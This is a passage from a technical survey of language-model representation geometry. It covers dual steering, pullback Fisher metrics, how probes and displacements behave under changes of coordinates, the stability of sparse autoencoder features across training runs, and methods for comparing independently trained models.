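Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds the probe to the average unembedding *w̄* instead of to the hidden vector. In the three-token model, the log-odds of "Berlin" against "Paris" are −2 times the first coordinate of the hidden vector, so the exact probe for Paris⇒Berlin is (−2, 0). Adding multiples of it to the hidden vector (4, 2) moves the vector through (0, 2), where the probability of "the" has risen from 11.9 to 78.7 percent. The first coordinate of *w̄* is the probability of "Paris" minus that of "Berlin",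 and the second is the probability of "the". Dual steering changes only the first coordinate, so it moves probability from "Paris" to "Berlin" and keeps "the" at 11.9 percent throughout.

The paper's main theorem generalises this example. Among all hidden vectors with a given probe score, the one whose prediction has the smallest KL divergence from the original prediction is a dual-steering point. At that point, moving to nearby vectors with the same score can't reduce the divergence, so the change in *w̄* must be perpendicular to the set of vectors with that score, and therefore parallel to *β*.

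If the probe fully determines the probability of the concept, and the concept only determines how each pair of words, such as "father" and "mother", shares its probability, then the KL divergence splits into two parts. The on-target part is fixed once the probe score is fixed, and the off-target part measures changes unrelated to the concept. Minimising the total KL divergence for a given probe score therefore minimises the off-target part.

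In practice, the method takes many small steps, finding each step *δ* by solving *Hδ* = *εβ*, where *ε* is a small number. This can fail when the model is confident. For example, if "father" and "uncle" are the only likely tokens, the unembeddings have almost no variance in the direction from "father" to "mother", and the equation has no usable solution. Park and colleagues therefore add 0.005 times the identity matrix to *H*.

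That repair depends on the coordinates. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Picozzi stretched the hidden vectors, compensated for the stretch, and calculated a similar step again, adding the identity matrix in the new coordinates. When converted back to the original coordinates, the new step typically differed from the original by more than the original's length. The error disappeared, up to rounding, when the added matrix was transformed along with the coordinates. Rotations leave the identity matrix unchanged, so they don't cause this error.

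### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues took hidden vectors in Gemma-3-4B from 10,000 passages of web text. They assembled more than 300 pairs of tokens for concepts such as verb⇒third-person and English⇒French. They used contexts in which the three most likely tokens were all on the same side of a concept and had a combined probability of at least 70 percent. They then steered until the probability of the target side, counting only the paired tokens, reached 99.99 percent.

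One context ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". The goal was to change the predicted next word from "maintain" or "operate" to "maintains" or "operates". Both methods succeeded, but along the way Euclidean steering moved a substantial share of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to", while dual steering moved probability directly between the paired verbs.

MetaCLIP-2 showed a similar difference. In this test, the caption's vector acts as the hidden vector and the images' vectors act as unembeddings. Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog made a picture of both animals the most likely image at intermediate steps. That picture fits neither side of the concept, so its probability shouldn't have changed.

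The researchers compared the methods at equal concept probabilities. They measured how much total probability the pairs retained, the KL divergence of the off-target predictions, and how far the off-target tokens or images moved in the ranking. Dual steering generally did better on these measures, though Euclidean steering sometimes kept the off-target divergence low too. It often did when the probe was the difference between two groups' average hidden vectors. This probe is built from hidden vectors, so adding it to a hidden vector doesn't mix types. Even then, off-target items could change places in the ranking.

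The theorem's assumptions did not hold exactly. Dual-steered vectors usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural contexts with the same probe score did, so the probes did not fully determine the concept. The guarantee that dual steering causes the least off-target change depends on those assumptions, but the comparison with Euclidean steering doesn't.

### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

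Most researchers who steer models change the vector at an intermediate layer, not the final one. The later layers transform this change before it reaches the output. If the change is a small step *δ*, the final vector moves by approximately *Jδ*, where the Jacobian *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to the intermediate one. Substituting *Jδ* into the squared length gives *δ*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*HJδ*. The matrix *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ* is the pullback metric for the intermediate layer.

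The pullback metric solves the problem of directions that later layers barely use, because it gives steps in those directions little length. If *J* multiplies the second coordinate by 0.01, a step along that axis has 1/10,000 of the squared length that the same step would have at the output. Just before the final RMSNorm, lengthening the stream vector has practically no effect on the output, so *G* gives that change a length of almost zero. The metric also gives the same lengths in equivalent copies of the model, because *J* changes to match each copy's coordinates.

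Picozzi tested the approximation on 11 models by making small changes a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. In 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000.

The metric is very uneven across directions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated it exactly in *FishBack* for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. At every layer they studied, it differed from the nearest multiple of the ordinary dot product by more than 97 percent. By a standard measure of effective dimension, only 2 to 17 percent of the dimensions contributed much, depending on the layer. Some unevenness is unavoidable, because when a prediction is concentrated on ten tokens, at most nine independent directions can have appreciable length.

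Wang and colleagues use *G* to choose a steering step. They multiply the probe by *J*ᵀ to carry it back to the earlier layer, then multiply the result by a regularised inverse of *G*. This gives the step that achieves a set change in the concept with the smallest predicted change in the output. They tested this method on three verb changes (run⇒runs, run⇒running and run⇒ran), comparing methods only at the same concept probability.

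The table gives median off-target KL divergences as multiples of FishBack's. The last column comes from the same procedure with *G* replaced by the identity matrix.

| Model and layers | Five other steering methods | FishBack without the metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layers 3 to 11 | 1.4 to 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | 2.2 to 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 | 1.8 to 3.6 | 2.5 |

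The last column is the better test of the metric, because the other methods also start from different directions. In that column, the metric helps, but less than in the headline figures. It made no significant difference in the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through. Wang and colleagues argue that testing three concepts is enough because theory already guarantees an advantage for any concept. But the guarantee covers only the second-order approximation, so the size of the advantage for larger steps and other concepts still has to be measured.

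### A geometry shared between models

Picozzi's September 2026 preprint claims that different language models share this output geometry. It compares ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and other designs. For each model, Picozzi calculated the Fisher–Rao distances between its predictions for 200 passages of natural text, then checked how closely other models agreed on the order of the pairs from nearest to farthest. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88. The same comparison using cosine distances between hidden vectors gave 0.62 for the middle layers and 0.61 for the last layer.

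The comparison doesn't require the models to have the same tokens or dimensions. To check whether different vocabularies were distorting it, Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the first byte of the text that follows. Across 21 pairs of models, agreement was 0.90 before the conversion and 0.91 after. At least 98 percent of the agreement remained after Picozzi controlled for similar spelling or for the predictions of a simple model based on short word sequences.

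These distances carry some information about meaning. Picozzi described each prompt by its distances from a fixed set of other prompts and trained a probe to sort prompts into eight categories. A probe trained on one model was right 66 percent of the time on another, compared with 72 percent on its own model and 12.5 percent by chance.

But this agreement is between the models' predictions, not their hidden vectors. Training pushes all the models towards the same probabilities, and two models that matched those probabilities perfectly would agree completely, whatever their hidden vectors looked like. Picozzi presents this as the explanation, and an experiment with artificial languages supports it. Changing the language changed the learned distances almost exactly as expected, while changing the architecture made little difference. Nielsen and colleagues proved that similar predictions don't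 guarantee similar hidden vectors. The figure of 0.62 may understate how similar the hidden vectors are, since an outlier dimension or a shared mean can dominate their cosines.

### What the metric leaves out

The pullback metric in these studies measures only the effect on the next prediction. This misses nothing at the final layer, because later positions don't read that layer's output. At earlier layers, attention can carry information to later positions, so the metric assigns zero length to a direction that affects only later predictions. For example, in a story about a doctor, the residual stream might contain the doctor's sex, which doesn't affect the next word but determines whether the model writes "he" or "she" ten words later.

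A metric could include later predictions by adding the squared lengths for each one, although those lengths depend on which tokens come next. Picozzi measured some later effects separately by adding up the KL divergence along continuations of four reference prompts. Steering with the metric instead of the ordinary dot product reduced this total by a factor of about 3 to 6 in four models. The metric came from those same prompts, so the result doesn't show how much it would reduce the divergence on other prompts.

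Distances also depend on context, so two directions or two tokens have no single distance between them. Averaging *G* over many contexts gives one fixed metric, but that metric depends on which contexts are chosen. And similar predictions don't imply similar meanings. "She paid the bill" and "The volcano erupted" might both make a full stop almost certain to come next, and their final vectors would then be close together by this measure.

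The metric also doesn't detect information that the model holds but doesn't use. Even if a probe can recover a fact from a direction, the metric gives that direction zero length if no later weights use it. Picozzi found a milder case of this by removing features that a sparse autoencoder had identified in Pythia-410M, one at a time. Across 303 removals, the metric's prediction had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation. A strongly active feature can therefore have little influence on the next token.

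The model may still be able to use a direction that has zero length. If the direction affects only one ReLU neuron, and that neuron's input is below zero, a small step along the direction doesn't change the prediction, so the derivative is zero. A larger step may raise the input above zero and change the prediction.

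## How researchers find meaningful directions without relying on axes

Rotation changes every coordinate of the residual stream, so interpretability researchers work with quantities that do not depend on the choice of axes, or they define a direction from something that rotates with the vectors, such as the difference between two groups of activations.

### Products that start and end at tokens

An attention head's query and key matrices, *W*_Q and *W*_K, depend on the axes of the stream and on the head's own axes. Multiplying the matrices together, with the token embeddings on both sides, removes both. If the columns of *E* are the token embeddings, the product

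*E*ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*E*

is a table with one row and one column for each token. Each entry is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key. A rotation turns *E* into *RE*, *W*_Q into *W*_Q*R*ᵀ and *W*_K into *W*_K*R*ᵀ. Every *R*ᵀ then stands next to an *R*, and they cancel.

The same happens in *UW*_O*W*_V*E*, where *U* is the unembedding matrix and *W*_O and *W*_V are the head's output and value matrices. This table shows how much attending to a given token raises the logit of each possible next token. The simplest table is *UE*, which shows how much each input token raises each logit with no layer in between. A model without layers could predict only from *UE*, so at best it could learn which tokens tend to follow which.

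These tables only partly describe a real model. The norm divides each embedding by its length, which rescales that token's row or column. After the first layer, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers. Yao and colleagues note that RoPE places a matrix between *W*_Qᵀ and *W*_K that depends on the two tokens' relative position, so a model with RoPE has a separate table for each relative position.

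With 50,257 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so it can be easier to study the middle of the product. *W*_O*W*_V turns one stream vector into another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A general linear change of coordinates *A* turns the product into *AW*_O*W*_V*A*⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K turns two stream vectors into one number, so it becomes (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*A*⁻¹, and its eigenvalues can change. For example, if this product starts as the 2×2 identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1, and stretching the second axis by a factor of 3 changes the second eigenvalue to 1/9. Rotation leaves the eigenvalues of both products unchanged.

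### A displacement and a probe

To find a direction for politeness, a researcher can subtract the average activation for rude texts from the average for polite texts. The result is a displacement from one point in the space to another. A linear probe for politeness is instead a rule that gives each activation a politeness score. A computer stores both as lists of *d* numbers, which makes them easy to treat as the same kind of object. Euclidean steering does this when it adds a probe to an activation.

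Yao and colleagues show that a displacement *v* and a probe *w* change differently when the coordinates change. If every activation *h* becomes *Ah* + *t*, the shift *t* cancels in the difference of means, so *v* becomes *Av*. To give the same readings as before, *w* has to become (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, and the probe's constant term has to change to absorb *t*. In the table, *v* and *w* start out equal.

| | Original | After a quarter turn | Second axis stretched by 3 |
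|---|---|---|---|
| displacement *v* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| probe *w* | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| dot product | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| cosine | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The dot product stays at 2 because it is the amount by which adding the displacement changes the probe's output. Other linear changes of coordinates could give the cosine any value above 0 and up to 1, preserving only its sign. Comparing a probe with a displacement by cosine is legitimate in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with folded gains, but not inside an attention head.

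Some methods of finding a vector also depend on the metric. Averaging and subtracting don't use lengths or angles, but training a probe with a penalty on its squared weights does. If the space is stretched and a new probe is trained there, it will usually not match the original probe converted to the stretched coordinates.

Yao and colleagues find that two interventions in a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests have different requirements. One experiment added a difference of means to the activations, and another removed each activation's component along it. Both worked. Adding a displacement doesn't require angles, but removing a component does. For example, removing the component of (2, 0) along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1). In the stretched copy, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (1, 3), and removing the component along it leaves (1.8, −0.6), which corresponds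 to (1.8, −0.2) in the original.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature both kinds of vector, one to represent it and a probe to read it. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1). A text with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" has the activation (5, 3). The dot product of this activation with the probe (1, −1) is 2, the amount of "cat", and its dot product with the probe (0, 1) is 3, the amount of "happy". This works because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's vector, even though the two feature vectors have a cosine of 0.71 and so are not at right angles to each other.

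Their proof allows much stranger arrangements. Suppose we have nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each feature and two spares, and each feature's vector is also its probe. If we add 3 times the first spare to every feature's vector and 3 times the second spare to every probe, a feature's vector and its probe will have a cosine of about 0.1, and the vectors of any two features will have a cosine of about 0.9. The probes can still read every feature accurately if few are active. So two feature directions can have a high cosine even if the features are unrelated. This arrangement requires long vectors, because if the feature vectors and probes all have lengths close to 1, each feature's vector and its probe must nearly coincide.

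### Many steering vectors with similar effects

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that different steering vectors can have nearly the same effect, so a vector that makes a model more polite does not necessarily represent politeness. To first order, adding a small vector *v* changes the logits by *Jv*, where *J* is now the Jacobian of the logits. If *Jv*₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector *v*₀, then adding *v* + *cv*₀ has the same first-order effect as adding *v*, for any number *c*.

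They tested two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on five traits that included formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer, and scored the resulting text with classifiers. Also adding a random vector perpendicular to the first changed the scores by an average of only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

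They also compared each difference of means with the direction in which the same activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

The vectors produce matching trait scores but different outputs. Steering Qwen for formality moved its next-token logits by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the first shift was 113.1 and the second was 118.2. The perpendicular vectors therefore change the model's output in ways that a classifier for one trait does not detect.

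The cosine of −0.54 for sentiment in Llama warrants particular caution because a direction of greatest variance has no preferred sign, so the same method could have returned the opposite vector. Since the two vectors point in such different directions, their similar scores may mean that neither changed the sentiment much.

The estimate of how much of the space has no effect is also weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. But 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, even if Llama uses all 4,096 dimensions of the space. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without variation are the ones that *J* maps to zero.

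A behavioural test cannot distinguish between steering vectors that produce the same results on that test. The vector also depends on which examples the researcher chooses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the activation differences for individual training pairs with their average. When the individual differences point in inconsistent directions, the average approximates each of them poorly, and the paper argues that it is likely to be a poor guide to the behaviour.

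### Why sparsity can single out directions

Probes and differences of means require a researcher to choose a concept first, but the shape of the activations can reveal directions without that choice. Suppose every activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and most strengths are zero for any one input. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along lines, one for each feature. Rotating or stretching the space can change the directions of these lines, but they remain lines, so a researcher can find them in any copy of the model without knowing where the axes are.

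Researchers can use kurtosis to find such lines when several features are active. Here kurtosis measures how heavy-tailed the activations are along one direction across many inputs, whereas the test for privileged axes compared the coordinates of the stream. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each is independently absent from 90 percent of inputs and otherwise has a strength of 3.16 or −3.16. The kurtosis is 10 along either feature's direction and 6.5 along the diagonal between them. The directions with the highest kurtosis are therefore the feature directions, and this remains true when the space is rotated.

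If the two strengths were instead independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the kurtosis would be 3 in every direction. The activations would form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular directions would describe it equally well. An elongated Gaussian cloud has a longest direction, but that direction depends on how distance is measured, because stretching the space can make the cloud round.

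The features also have to be sparse. When many independent features are active at once, their sum approaches a Gaussian and the lines disappear. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most *k* features are active at once, linear probes can read every feature from a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to *k*² times the logarithm of the number of features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but only if few are active at once.

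### What sparse autoencoders assume

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this idea to a model's activations. Its encoder calculates the strength of each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the features' directions. Training reduces the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction while keeping most strengths at zero. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Concepts* that the method also assumes each feature corresponds to a single direction.

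The squared distance also makes SAE training depend on the metric. Yao and colleagues point out that if someone stretches the activations and converts the SAE to match, the feature strengths stay the same but the reconstruction errors stretch. For example, if one SAE has an error of (1, 0) and another has an error of (0, 0.5), the second has the smaller error. After the second axis is stretched by a factor of 3, the errors have lengths 1 and 1.5, so the first SAE has the smaller error. Training a new SAE on the stretched activations could therefore produce different directions.

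An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations by combining 3,200 known directions, about 20 at a time. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features only on average across a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200.

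They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real data. All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the directions, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. The test was hard because random directions in 100 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.1 with each other. Hu and colleagues' proof guarantees a unique answer for 20 active features only when these overlaps are below 1/39, or about 0.026.

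### How stable the directions are between runs

Real activations come with no list of correct features, so researchers train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and compare the results. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of 32,768 features in Pythia 160M, and 30 percent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE matched no feature in the other eight.

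Larger SAEs are less stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8 percent of features had a match in a second run for SAEs with 512 features, compared with 54.5 percent for SAEs with 32,768.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They also tried other types of SAE. They call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 percent.

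| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this table, the types that reconstruct the activations better are less stable. More training reduced TopK's unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8 percent.

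The unstable features contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction in one test and unstable features in another. They removed four times as many unstable features because those are active less often, yet removing the stable ones still harmed next-token prediction more. Automatic explanations of the unstable features also tended to describe spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent of explanations for stable features.

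Some instability may come from features that share a subspace. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, Gerasimov and colleagues used 80 features with general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. Different runs found the same plane but chose different directions within it.

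In GPT-2, too, directions learned in one run described the space of unstable features in other runs well. But the effective dimension of the unstable features was about 60 percent of the full space's dimension, compared with 80 percent for the stable ones. Because the unstable features spanned much more than a single plane, overlap between runs is less surprising than in the artificial test. Gerasimov and colleagues say their evidence supports this mechanism but doesn't prove that it causes every unstable feature.

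Comparisons can overstate stability if the SAEs start with the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, had used one random seed for all of them. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another method, archetypal SAEs, to shared starting weights. It also proposes a training method that made SAEs on Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds.

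Every comparison here uses ordinary cosine similarity, so stretching the space could move a pair's score above or below the 0.7 threshold. Transferring an SAE to a different model also requires a map between the two models' spaces.

### Controls with random networks

A direction can look meaningful even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the automatic interpretability scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those from trained models.

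A random network still passes on information about its input tokens, which may be enough to produce features with plausible descriptions. *SAEBench* (2025) found that probes on the residual stream of a random Pythia-1B were 84 percent accurate, compared with 94 percent for the trained model. SAEs from the trained model did better than those from the random one on most tests with labelled concepts, but not on targeted probe perturbation, which measures how selectively the removal of features affects a probe. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, even though automatic explanations could still score highly.

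Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. In one version, the decoder's directions were random and fixed. In another, each direction could move as long as its cosine with its starting value stayed at or above 0.8. In the results they highlight, the restricted SAEs had an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When only a few features were used to identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively.

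High scores therefore do not prove that an SAE has found a model's own features. Learned directions could still be better than random ones, because the looser restriction leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that value, whereas the best match to that feature among 73,728 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09.

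### Distances between features

Li and colleagues asked whether SAE features that are active together also have similar directions. They used an SAE with about 16,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They grouped the features by these co-occurrences, without using the directions, and called the groups lobes. One lobe was active mainly on mathematics and code.

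A second grouping, based only on the cosines between directions, agreed with the first far better than chance, at 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A linear classifier also predicted a feature's lobe from its direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions. These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the pattern is, because chance produces very little variation with so many features.

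Stretching the space could change the grouping by cosine, but a flat boundary between two lobes would stay flat and still separate them. Neither test explains why the lobes exist. They may exist because features active on code all contain some component common to code, much as every token embedding in GPT-J contains a shared centroid.

Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, such as the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would form if the step from "man" to "woman" equalled the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search found mostly noise. In Gemma's earliest layer, the direction of greatest variance tracked word length, so a long name such as "Switzerland" distorted the comparison between countries and capitals. The parallelograms became much clearer after they projected out such directions using linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate known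 groups. Some improvement was to be expected, because the method used the groups to choose the directions.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts do not fit on one line. Engels and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the feature needs a plane to distinguish them.

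Shrinking the second coordinate to a fifth of its size turns the circle into an ellipse. Tuesday moves to (0.62, 0.16) and Sunday to (0.62, −0.16). The distance between them is now 0.31, while Tuesday is 0.41 from Monday, so Tuesday's nearest neighbour has changed. But anyone who travels around the ellipse still meets the days in their usual order. (A reflection would reverse the order, without changing which days are next to each other on the loop.)

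A linear change also preserves the step from each day to the next. On the circle, a rotation *T* by a seventh of a turn moves each day to the next. After a linear change *A*, the matrix *ATA*⁻¹ does the same on the ellipse, and applying it seven times still returns every day to its starting point. It is therefore safer to claim that a model represents the week as a loop than to claim that the loop is round or that the days are evenly spaced.

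A linear probe measures only one direction at a time, so reading a curved structure can require a more flexible probe. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has finitely many dimensions and works equally well after any stretch or shift, it must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-1 family. Degree 2 adds squares and products of coordinates, which can describe both circles and ellipses. In Pythia models, simple degree-2 probes score 17 to 20 points higher than linear ones on a test of agreement between tokens, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

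### Neurons, where the axes are real

The nonlinear function in an MLP layer fixes the neurons' axes, but researchers need experiments to tell whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in the same layer.

In an early paper on this question, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units of image classifiers with the images that scored highest along random directions in the same layers. Judging only by eye, they thought both sets were equally coherent, so they suggested that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains the meaning.

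In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues tested whether a network's own axes match recognizable concepts better than rotated axes do. They matched each of the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to labelled visual concepts. They then applied a random rotation to the units' activations and repeated the matching. A rotation loses no information, but the rotated units matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts, so the network's own axes were special, at least in that layer.

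Even an axis that the architecture fixes may not stand for a single concept. Paulo and Belrose explain that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This is a main reason researchers train SAEs.

### Testing whether the model uses a direction

Since a probe can find information that the model never uses, researchers test a direction by changing the activations along it and seeing how the output changes. This test does not depend on the choice of axes, because adding *v* in one model has the same effect on the output as adding *Av* in an equivalent copy whose activations are multiplied by *A*. Engels and colleagues ran such a test on the circle of weekdays. When they moved a model's activations to a different point on the circle, its answers to questions about adding days changed accordingly.

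An intervention shows that a change matters, but not that the researcher has found the only natural way to describe it. Korznikov and colleagues used SAE features to edit one property of an entity while leaving others alone, and the restricted SAEs did as well as the fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72). Researchers can combine directions from a long list in many ways to produce the same displacement, so an edit can succeed even if no single direction corresponds to the property.

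Researchers can strengthen the test by comparing the change with a random change of the same size, but size depends on the choice of metric. Suppose a change of one unit along the first axis alters a model's answer, and a random change of one unit along the second does not. In a copy of the model with the second axis stretched by 10, a random change of one unit along that axis corresponds to only 0.1 units in the original, so its effect would be much weaker. Researchers can instead match the two changes by their total effect on the model's predictions, just as the tests of dual steering matched changes by the probability of the concept.

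## Whether independently trained models share a geometry

Two training runs of the same architecture start from different random weights, so each can end up with its own orientation of the residual stream. Even two models with identical outputs could have different numbers in every coordinate. If the same distances or neighbours appear in both runs, they are unlikely to be an accident of either one. Yao and colleagues ask for this evidence before anyone generalises from one set of weights.

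Separately trained models never produce exactly equal outputs, so the theorem about equal outputs doesn't establish whether they share a geometry. Researchers therefore have to measure how well the models' vectors match.

### Three ways to compare two models

Each method begins by running the same inputs through both models and collecting the vectors at one reading point. This gives two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input. Subtracting each table's average row from all its rows removes any component those rows share.

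Procrustes alignment looks for the best rotation from one table to the other:

1. Calculate *X*ᵀ*Y*, which records how each coordinate of one model varies with each coordinate of the other.
2. Write the result as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, as Muon does with a gradient.
3. Set all the strengths in Σ to 1. The rotation *R* = *UV*ᵀ brings *XR* as close to *Y* as any rotation can.
4. Measure the remaining difference, preferably on inputs that were not part of the fit.

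The last step matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so it can fit a small sample well by chance. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that the method also needs equal dimensions and a known pairing of the rows. It cites a study of convolutional networks trained from different starting points, in which a rotation aligned the later layers as accurately as an unrestricted linear map.

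Linear CKA compares two models without fitting a map between them. Within each model, it calculates the dot product of the vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives two tables of the same size even if the models have different dimensions. The score is the cosine between the two tables, with each treated as one long vector. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either model's space doesn't change the score.

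Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement uses even less of the geometry. For each input, it lists the *k* nearest other inputs in each model and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. The score is the average of these fractions. Any change that keeps the order of the distances leaves the score the same.

Suppose one model places "cat" at (1, 0), "dog" at (0.8, 0.6) and "invoice" at (−0.5, 0), and a second model has the same points with the second axis stretched by a factor of 3. The stretch lowers CKA from 1 to 0.74. It also changes cat's nearest neighbour from dog to invoice, and invoice's from dog to cat, so the neighbour score with *k* = 1 falls to 1/3. A rotation would have left both scores at 1.

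A measure that ignores stretching, such as CCA, would give these two models a perfect score, but it would do the same for any other three points that don't lie on one line. This happens because, as Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019, a measure that ignores all invertible matrices cannot distinguish a related model from an unrelated one when there are too few inputs for the number of dimensions.

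### One rotation between Pythia models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) used Procrustes alignment to test whether separately trained transformers differ only by a rotation. This single-author preprint covers small models: a 104,000-parameter toy transformer that tracks nested brackets, and nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models, each trained from a different random seed.

McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one model's residual stream, applied it to another's, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. In Pythia, the average scores at different points in the network ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were all negative from the end of the third layer onwards. After McCann rotated the second model's activations, the SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. In the toy model, rotation brought the score to within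 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own model.

Reconstruction is a lenient test, though. The toy model's SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random Gaussian vectors with a matching mean and covariance, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated activations from other seeds. Much of the recovery may therefore come from aligning the directions of high variance, whether or not individual features match.

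McCann's more demanding test compares when features are active. McCann applied the same SAE to both models' activations for the same text, then correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in the other. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from less than 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation therefore recovers some of the features' behaviour, but a large part still differs.

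These results also don't establish that the true relation between the models is a rotation, because Procrustes always returns an orthogonal matrix, even for unrelated data. To show that a rotation is enough, McCann would have to compare it with the best unrestricted linear map, as the study of convolutional networks did.

### A match that the rotation should have destroyed

McCann also trained separate SAEs on the different Pythia models and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. In the middle layers, the average cosine between a direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with McCann's other claim, that the rotation between two models is like one drawn uniformly at random.

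The paper's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated space, but a rotation would turn the decoder directions too. If a feature points along (1, 0) in one model, and a quarter turn relates the two models, an SAE trained on the second model should find the feature at (0, 1), so the cosine between the two decoder directions would be 0. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 features would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

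One possible explanation is that the SAEs shared a random seed, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did, and their decoders stayed close to the same starting weights. Training McCann's SAEs from different seeds would test this. Rotating the decoder directions before comparing them would be another test. If the models share features up to a random rotation, the cosines should be near 0.16 before the directions are rotated and high afterward.

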